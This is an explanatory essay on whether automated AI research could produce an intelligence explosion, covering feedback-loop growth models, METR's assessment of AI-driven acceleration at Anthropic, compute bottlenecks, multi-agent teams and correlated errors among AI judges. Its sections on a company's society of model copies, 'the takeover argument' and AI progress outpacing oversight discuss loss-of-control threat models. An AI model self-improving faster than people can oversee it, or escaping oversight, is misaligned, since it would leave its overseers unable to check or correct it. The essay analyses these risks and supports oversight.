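Two of the paper's authors discuss these shortages in a short METR note (2026). They don't find the evidence for any of the shortages overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

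### Several loops at once

A company might be able to fix its own shortages by using AI to earn money for chips and data, and to help design and build the chips.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), examines separate feedback loops for software, chip design and chip production. On its account, a loop can accelerate by itself if doubling all the effort that has ever gone into it would more than double its output. Loops that can't accelerate alone may still do so together, because their strengths add up. If software had a strength of 0.7 and chip design had 0.5, the total would be 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration.

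Davidson and colleagues guessed that the software loop had about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself once AI did all the work. They gave chip design about 65%, chip production about 80% and all three together about 90%. These figures assume that nobody tries to slow the process. The loops are likely to succeed or fail together, since all three would be weak if extra intelligence didn't help much with research.

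This is a better argument for fast growth than for a hard takeoff. The chip loops are the most likely to accelerate, but they are also slower, so other companies and governments would have more time to notice and respond.

World population is a real example of accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people had more ideas about how to produce food, and more food supported more people. Population growth then slowed. Davidson and colleagues expect any accelerating process to eventually meet a limit and turn into an S-shaped curve.

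*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of growth with many areas of research. Progress and automation in one area make research in other areas more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

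Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes further software progress 0.7% faster, and the same is true of chips. Progress in either one would fade by itself. But suppose a 1% improvement in chips also makes software progress 0.4% faster, and vice versa. If both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by about 1.1%, which is enough for growth to run away. If these cross-effects were half as large, the speedup would be about 0.9%, and progress in both would fade.

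Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of other sectors automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years.

The 5% is a modest assumption, but the full automation of software research is not. If some research tasks still need people, growth in the model can become explosive only if AI takes over those tasks fast enough. The simulation doesn't show that AI will do this. It also shares the other models' assumptions about how research works, including that simple formulas for diminishing returns will hold far beyond anything people have observed.

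### How long each trip round the loop takes

The equations also assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a company trains a model, puts it to work on research and uses the results to train the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Audio feedback also grows in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that far. A continuous equation describes steps this short well enough, but an AI company's steps may last months.

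Singular growth is impossible if improvements feed back in steps of a fixed length. Suppose the exponent is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A goes to infinity at the end of year 1. If improvements feed back only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the following years. This is very fast, but A is still finite on every date. Larger gains wouldn't change that, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total.

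Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips round the loop fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

The first condition is met only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. A million trips then take a little over 14 years, but the total time keeps rising without limit, so growth can't be singular however large the gains are. If each trip instead takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and even a gain as small as adding 1 to A on every trip is enough.

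Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AIs doing this work also run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. In Ord's version, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year. Now suppose no doubling can take less than half a year, perhaps because new chips take time to make.

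| Computing speed compared with the start | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a half-year minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 3.75 | 4 |
| 32 times | 3.875 | 4.5 |
| 64 times | 3.94 | 5 |
| Infinite | 4 | never |

With no minimum doubling time, computing speed goes to infinity at year 4. With a half-year minimum, it is 16 times its starting value by then and quadruples every year after that.

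The original model was more gradual. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that human researchers halved the cost of computing every four years, and that the rate of progress would double once there was an equally large community of AI researchers. If a year's spending at the starting price bought as much AI as the whole human computer science community, progress became infinite after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending, it took a little over 21 years.

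Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped working. In a middle case, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff thought the research community's capacity could still grow at least 100-fold by then, which might bring a century of inventions in a single year.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Developing a new technology for printing chips can take decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training can take months. An AI can revise its own harness in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful improvements if the model inside the harness never changed.

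Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could therefore happen in stages. Progress would start at a human pace, then accelerate as AI shortened the self-improvement loop. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, growth would continue at a much higher, roughly constant percentage rate until AI approached some ceiling and levelled off.

A minimum generation time is a good reason to doubt models that predict infinite growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt a hard takeoff, which could still happen if the minimum is short enough. If the minimum in Solomonoff's example were a week, computing speed would have risen 256-fold by year 4 and about two million-fold three months later. A minimum generation time also doesn't limit how much AI improves on each trip. In the example with one trip a year, A still passed three million after five trips.

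For this reason, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. The companies could report separate figures for the first stage of training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Why a tenfold speed-up could still be dangerous

AI could cause serious problems without any runaway growth. Suppose it makes AI research ten times faster and the speed-up never gets larger. Progress would follow the same kind of curve as before, but AI would advance as much during a six-month safety test as it previously did in five years.

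AI could speed up safety research too, so the danger depends on which work it speeds up most. Ord expects AI progress to speed up more than the things that keep it safe, including research on controlling AI, discussions inside companies and society's ability to understand and respond. This seems plausible, because a court case or a public debate can't go ten times faster just because an AI drafts the documents.

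Each new model would also be a larger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm moderately powerful AI causes before facing something much more powerful.

### Why early measurements can't settle the outcome

Measuring the loop as it speeds up can't show for certain where it will end. Suppose researchers follow a company for the first 22 months of the example with an exponent of 1.2. A rises tenfold, and all their data fit a curve that goes to infinity at year 5. If ideas then become much harder to find and the exponent drops to 0.8, A reaches only 320 by year 5, but the data from the first 22 months are the same.

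A self-improvement loop that was fading could also start to run away if AI took over the last part of research that still needed people.

A steady rise in the percentage growth rate doesn't make growth singular, meaning infinite by a finite date. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would increase about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite on every later date, even though under many economic models the early growth would suggest that it was heading for infinity.

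Near the threshold, the prediction depends on differences in the exponent far smaller than anyone can measure in AI research. With k at 1 and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity in year 50 if the exponent is 1.02, but never does if it is 0.98.

Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. But it would help to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how much companies can shorten each round of self-improvement.

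## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

Outsiders can rarely observe the improvement loop because AI companies keep most of the relevant data private. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI.

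### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, which METR didn't try itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

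Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's central analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

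The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

The later, unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more likely. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Without them, the data could show a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that Mythos may have been an unusually large model, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend.

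METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, then without AI's contribution it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on it either. One of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

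All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. They don't show whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at messier work, or that AI is improving itself without people. As METR understood it, AI working alone could not yet add a great deal to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### How far can readers trust the result?

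Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. But without it, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the questions that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

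METR disclosed other limitations. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Still, METR did more than repeat Anthropic's publicity. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report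 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

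### From twice the pace to ten times the speed

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the result implies something much more dramatic about Anthropic's researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers about ten times faster. The argument has four steps, and each makes an assumption:

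1. **AI caused the doubling.** METR's own guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and the doubling itself is uncertain.
2. **Algorithms had to speed up more than the models did.** Cotra assumes that a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute has not been growing faster, so better algorithms must account for all the acceleration. Their growth rate would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times what it was. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty in the first step.
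3. **Researchers had to speed up more than the algorithms did.** Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that making researchers four times faster only doubles the rate of discovery. The researchers would then have to be 4 to 9 times faster.
4. **Ideas are getting harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 for this reason, and says that it could be substantially higher or lower.

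The second step is arithmetic. Suppose that training compute and better algorithms each used to add one unit of progress per year. If training compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three, triple their earlier rate, to double the total from two units to four. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would need to speed up only 2.5 times.

Small changes in these assumptions have large effects. If researchers' work counts for 30% of discovery instead of half, the third step gives 10 to 39 instead of 4 to 9. If the starting figure is METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, the second step gives 1.6 to 1.8 and the third gives only about 2.6 to 3.2.

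Cotra finds some support in informal polls from October, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside, so that they think, read, talk and write ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many staff might never have the same effect, because ten people generally can't do ten times as much useful work as one.

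Cotra adds that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation also assumes that each new model will speed up researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. METR's measurement of the past year can't establish that.

### Code, surveys and experiments

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In a test of speeding up training code, the models made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures,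 and Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. It also doesn't show an equal increase in research, because programming is only part of a researcher's job.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. A simple economic model says that if researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by the square root of the increase in code:

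√8 ≈ 2.8

The gain stays at about 2.8 even if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers will spend less time on code, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much of it. If they are good substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time on code, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

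The eightfold increase in code produced by Anthropic's staff also counts against the idea that the non-coding half of the job is a rigid bottleneck. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, researchers would have a use for at most twice as much code, because even if coding took no time, they could only double the time they spent on everything else.

Some of the extra code may not have been very useful. AI often takes more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if the code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as wordy as before, and AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the gain for researchers falls to a factor of around 2. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart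 of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Some may also write more code because it has become more fun.

Kwa's best guess is that programming agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The simple model gives a gain of 2.8 times, which would rise to 3.2 if AI also made the rest of their work 1.3 times faster. But research also depends on chips, and under one set of assumptions, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes the whole research process only about 1.8 times faster.

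AI's contribution could have grown between Kwa's spring figure and Cotra's autumn one, but a fourfold difference is large for a few months. Cotra's method gives about the same answer as Kwa's if the overall speed-up is 1.4 instead of 2, so much of the disagreement could come from uncertainty about how fast Anthropic is progressing.

Surveys asking people how much AI helps them are not very reliable either. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the company would do equally well without AI if its staff worked four times as fast, which is what the figure seems to mean. In METR's own survey (2026), technical workers reported that AI made them about three times faster but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value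 because people use AI most on their least important tasks.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The best way to measure how much AI helps is to choose at random which tasks people can use it on. METR did this with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down by about 20%, even though they believed it had sped them up by about the same amount. That result is now far out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with a second trial. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the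 ones it helped least, so the trial would understate the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

### How strong is the loop?

A company could be doing AI research twice as fast as before and still be far from an intelligence explosion, because later models might add little to the speed-up once AI has automated the easy work.

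Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research productivity rises with each additional point on a capabilities index. In their calibration, each point would have to add about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself, but they estimate that it adds about 9%. These percentages compound, so ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at the estimated rate and about 4 times as productive at the required rate. On these figures, the feedback from capabilities to research productivity would have to be about 1.6 times as strong as estimated for acceleration to sustain itself.

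Ramez Naam, who made the argument about Intel, thinks it is much further away and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Estimates can differ this much because the strengths of the loop's separate links multiply. If one person judged each of three links to be 1.7 times weaker than another person did, they would judge the whole loop to be almost five times weaker.

They may also start from different amounts of progress. Anthropic might tune its models more to its internal tests than to public ones, which would exaggerate the improvement. Naam tried to correct Mythos Preview's score by rescaling it. If the model improved less than it seemed to, there is less acceleration to attribute to AI.

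METR's result gives some reason to think the loop is stronger than people had believed. Before the assessment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But whether the result puts the loop above or below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold depends on how much faster the researchers have become. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 27 index points while AI was making its researchers faster:

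| How much faster researchers became | Average gain per index point |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 44 times | 15% |

If the models gained only 16 or 17 points, a tenfold speed-up would reach 15% per point. So Cotra's figure is consistent with a loop above or below the threshold, but a threefold speed-up would put the loop well below it.

The result fits Naam's estimate less well. A loop five times too weak would add only about 3% to researchers' speed per point on the same scale. Researchers would become three times faster only after the models gained about 39 points, roughly twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, Naam is probably too pessimistic. The lower estimates in METR's range, such as 1.1, would be mostly consistent with Naam's view.

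### Chips for experiments

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders have to rely on older data to judge whether a chip shortage could stop the self-improvement loop.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work could replace computing power. Their first model suggested that the two were good substitutes, so a company with a vast AI workforce could make rapid progress without many more chips. Their second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, suggested that extra researchers are of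 little use without extra chips.

This assumption determines whether the same historical data show a growing supply of computing power for experiments or a growing shortage. Suppose a company gets five times as many chips for research while its largest AI models need ten times as much computing power. In the first model, the company has five times as much computing power for experiments. In the second, it can run only half as many experiments of the relevant size as before.

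Cotra's assumption that researchers and chips matter equally falls between these two results. If extra researchers were almost useless without extra chips, even making researchers ten times faster would have done little for Anthropic. METR's finding that AI caused most of the acceleration therefore counts against the most severe version of the bottleneck, at least for now. It doesn't show that researchers could become another ten times faster before chips ran short.

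*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested important innovations on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. With these included, the researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000 times.

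This makes past progress a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed supply of chips. If the best new ideas are like the transformer, an AI workforce might not recognise them in small experiments.

The shortage needn't be permanent, because companies keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. On Greenblatt's assumptions about how much chips matter, total research input would then grow about 1.6-fold a year even if AI stopped getting more helpful. Such progress could be very fast, but it would depend on outside investment, so it would not be self-sustaining acceleration.

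### Where the competing views make different predictions

Better measurements may not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that competing views of automated AI research predict much the same early data. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a bottleneck would both have predicted that AI would write most of the code by now and that progress on well-specified tasks would speed up. They disagree about what happens when the easily automated work runs out.

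It is therefore better to measure research judgement than the amount of code. METR began to do this in its update of November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One task asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, which is part of METR's job. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

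These are only two kinds of task, and METR tested only public models, which are weaker than those inside the companies. But a model that can't design a useful evaluation probably can't yet run a research program without people to choose its direction. If scores on such tasks stay low while programming keeps improving, there will be better evidence for a bottleneck. If they start to rise as quickly as programming scores did, the case for an explosion will be much stronger, because human judgement is one of the last parts of the loop that AI companies can't automate.

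## Can the social side of intelligence be supplied inside one system?

AI companies already run their models as many agents that divide up work and check one another. So even if advanced intelligence has to be social, one company might be able to supply the whole society. Thousands of copies of a model could specialise, argue and share what they learned, and all of them could have the same owner or serve the same goal.

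Evans and colleagues come close to granting that one system could supply the social side of intelligence internally. They imagine an agent that copies itself to work on a hard problem. Any copy that gets stuck can create its own group, and the groups disappear once they have solved the problem. They present this as an alternative to a single giant mind, but people outside the system might not notice much difference.

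### Why a society of copies could be fast

If the collective-brain theory is right, a company's AI researchers could make fast progress because of their numbers and perfect copying, as long as their ideas varied enough. Their numbers could also grow quickly. A human population takes decades to double, but a company can double its AI researchers by buying twice as many chips or by halving the computing power each one needs.

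Small versions of the cultural ratchet already exist with AI agents in place of people. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes AI agents that reused methods from their own earlier research and combined them into new ones without being told to. The experimenters then ran three identical AI laboratories at once and let each read the others' papers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a similar environment called Station, where an AI reviewer decides which papers enter an archive that later agents can read and cite.

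In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers what would happen if AI researchers helped one another a little, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of a million is 6, so each researcher in a population of a million would contribute twice as much as one in a population of 1,000. The larger population would do 2,000 times as much research with 1,000 times as many researchers. If that research increased the population, the percentage growth rate would keep rising, though the population would still be finite at any given date. Ord warns that duplicated work or a shortage of good ideas could easily cancel the effect.

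### Do teams of AI agents beat one agent?

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so it may do better for that reason alone. A fair comparison gives both the same amount of computing power, which researchers usually measure in tokens.

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models from three companies on six kinds of work, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without checking them. The other three used a coordinator, a debate between equals, or both.

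| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

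The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%. Across all the tests and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. Making an object in Minecraft may take only three steps: look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft it. The teams still gave separate agents jobs such as checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

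Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and tend to hurt when it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 further cases. But the statistical pattern behind it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the fact that all the data came from only six tests. If the rule holds, a company will need teams less for any given task as its models improve, though it might still want them for research problems at the limit of what its models can do.

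The rule did badly in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with either a single agent or a team of three. The teams' success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Bad design probably explains some of the gap, because the planning agent couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use.

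There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that splitting up a model's thinking helps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing information can't add to what it reveals about the answer. If one agent reads a 100-page file and sends another a one-page summary, the summary can't contain more evidence than the file. A single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read should therefore do at least as well as a team that passes messages about the same material.

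Tran and Kiela compared single agents with debating teams on questions that require linking several facts. With 100 tokens for thinking, which was too few for useful reasoning, debating teams averaged 37% and single agents 29%. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and debating teams 38%. At every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when the material is so long or messy that one agent loses track of it.

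The theorem applies only when the team starts with the same information as the single agent. It doesn't cover scientists who have run different experiments, or a critic who knows something the author doesn't. So it gives good reason to doubt that copies would gain much just by talking to each other, but it doesn't count against the value of outside information.

These results are mixed for the takeover argument. They weaken the claim that one AI needs an internal society, since a single agent often does as well as a team. They also suggest that a million copies would achieve much less than a million times as much as one, at least on work that doesn't divide easily. Communication is part of the reason. Kim and colleagues estimate that a ten-agent team would need about 157 rounds of reasoning for a job that takes one agent about seven. But they tested at most nine agents, and a large organisation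 doesn't need everyone to talk to everyone else.

Equal-budget tests are also a poor measure of speed. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, but ten agents can split it and finish in 12. The team uses 20% more computing power but finishes more than eight times as fast. A company racing its competitors might gladly pay for the extra computing power.

### Why models make the same mistakes

A group of critics is useful only if some of them notice what the others miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection.

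Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of extra opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine AI models that judged the same items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of them, when independent judges would almost never have failed together. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

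independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges hardly helps, since a million with the same correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. Copies of a single model would probably be even more alike.

This calculation is about voting on the same question. A million copied researchers, each working on a different problem, would still get a lot done. But they would have trouble checking one another, because one copy's mistake may look right to all the others.

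Using models from different companies seems an obvious solution, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. That depends on how often each model is wrong (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation between their errors (ρ):

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

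Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, still more than three times the rate for unrelated errors.

When Gorbett and colleagues used one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Choosing a more accurate checker mattered more than choosing one from a different family.

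Mixing models didn't improve teamwork much either. In a small trial on web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 leading models and found questions in open-ended mathematics and programming that all of them got wrong. If every model fails on the same 5% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can score above 95%. On one set of science questions, this limit appeared when the models had to write their own answers but almost vanished when they could choose from a list. Research is more like writing an answer, because scientists don't start with a list of hypotheses that is guaranteed to include the right one.

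People share mistakes too, and whole scientific fields have been wrong for decades. So these figures show that a group of AIs is less diverse than its size suggests, but not that it is less diverse than a group of human experts.

### What closed systems have achieved

Board games provided the first impressive examples of a system that supplied its own opponents. In self-play, a program plays against itself and learns from who wins, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached nearly the level of the best human backgammon players this way in the early 1990s. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through self-play, won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

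Self-play can also leave gaps in a system's skill. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by playing itself. The attacking program learned to surround a large ring of KataGo's stones without KataGo responding to the threat, and won more than 97% of its games. A strong amateur could then beat KataGo with the same trick. Millions of games against itself had not taught KataGo to defend against this. But another AI found the weakness, so a company might be able to train its own AIs to look for such weaknesses.

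A much newer example comes from mathematics. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, reached a complete proof on the third day of a run. The system later improved the result twice.

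The conjecture is about formulas whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. One of PSI's examples is

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the output by 0.5, while flipping x₃ changes it by only 0.1, so x₄ has much more influence. The conjecture is that if the output varies enough and no term multiplies too many bits together, at least one bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer could predict a quantum computer's answer by reading the influential bits one after another. A quantum computer therefore couldn't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

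The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was a hard problem that experts cared about. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that some researchers had built their whole research programs around it. He thinks people would very likely have proved it with more years of work.

The proof is strong evidence that copies of one model can produce important new ideas in mathematics, but weaker evidence that they did so by working as a society, because Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's research system contributed beyond the model itself. The system also drew on human knowledge. People had posed the problem and shown why it mattered, and the proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others.

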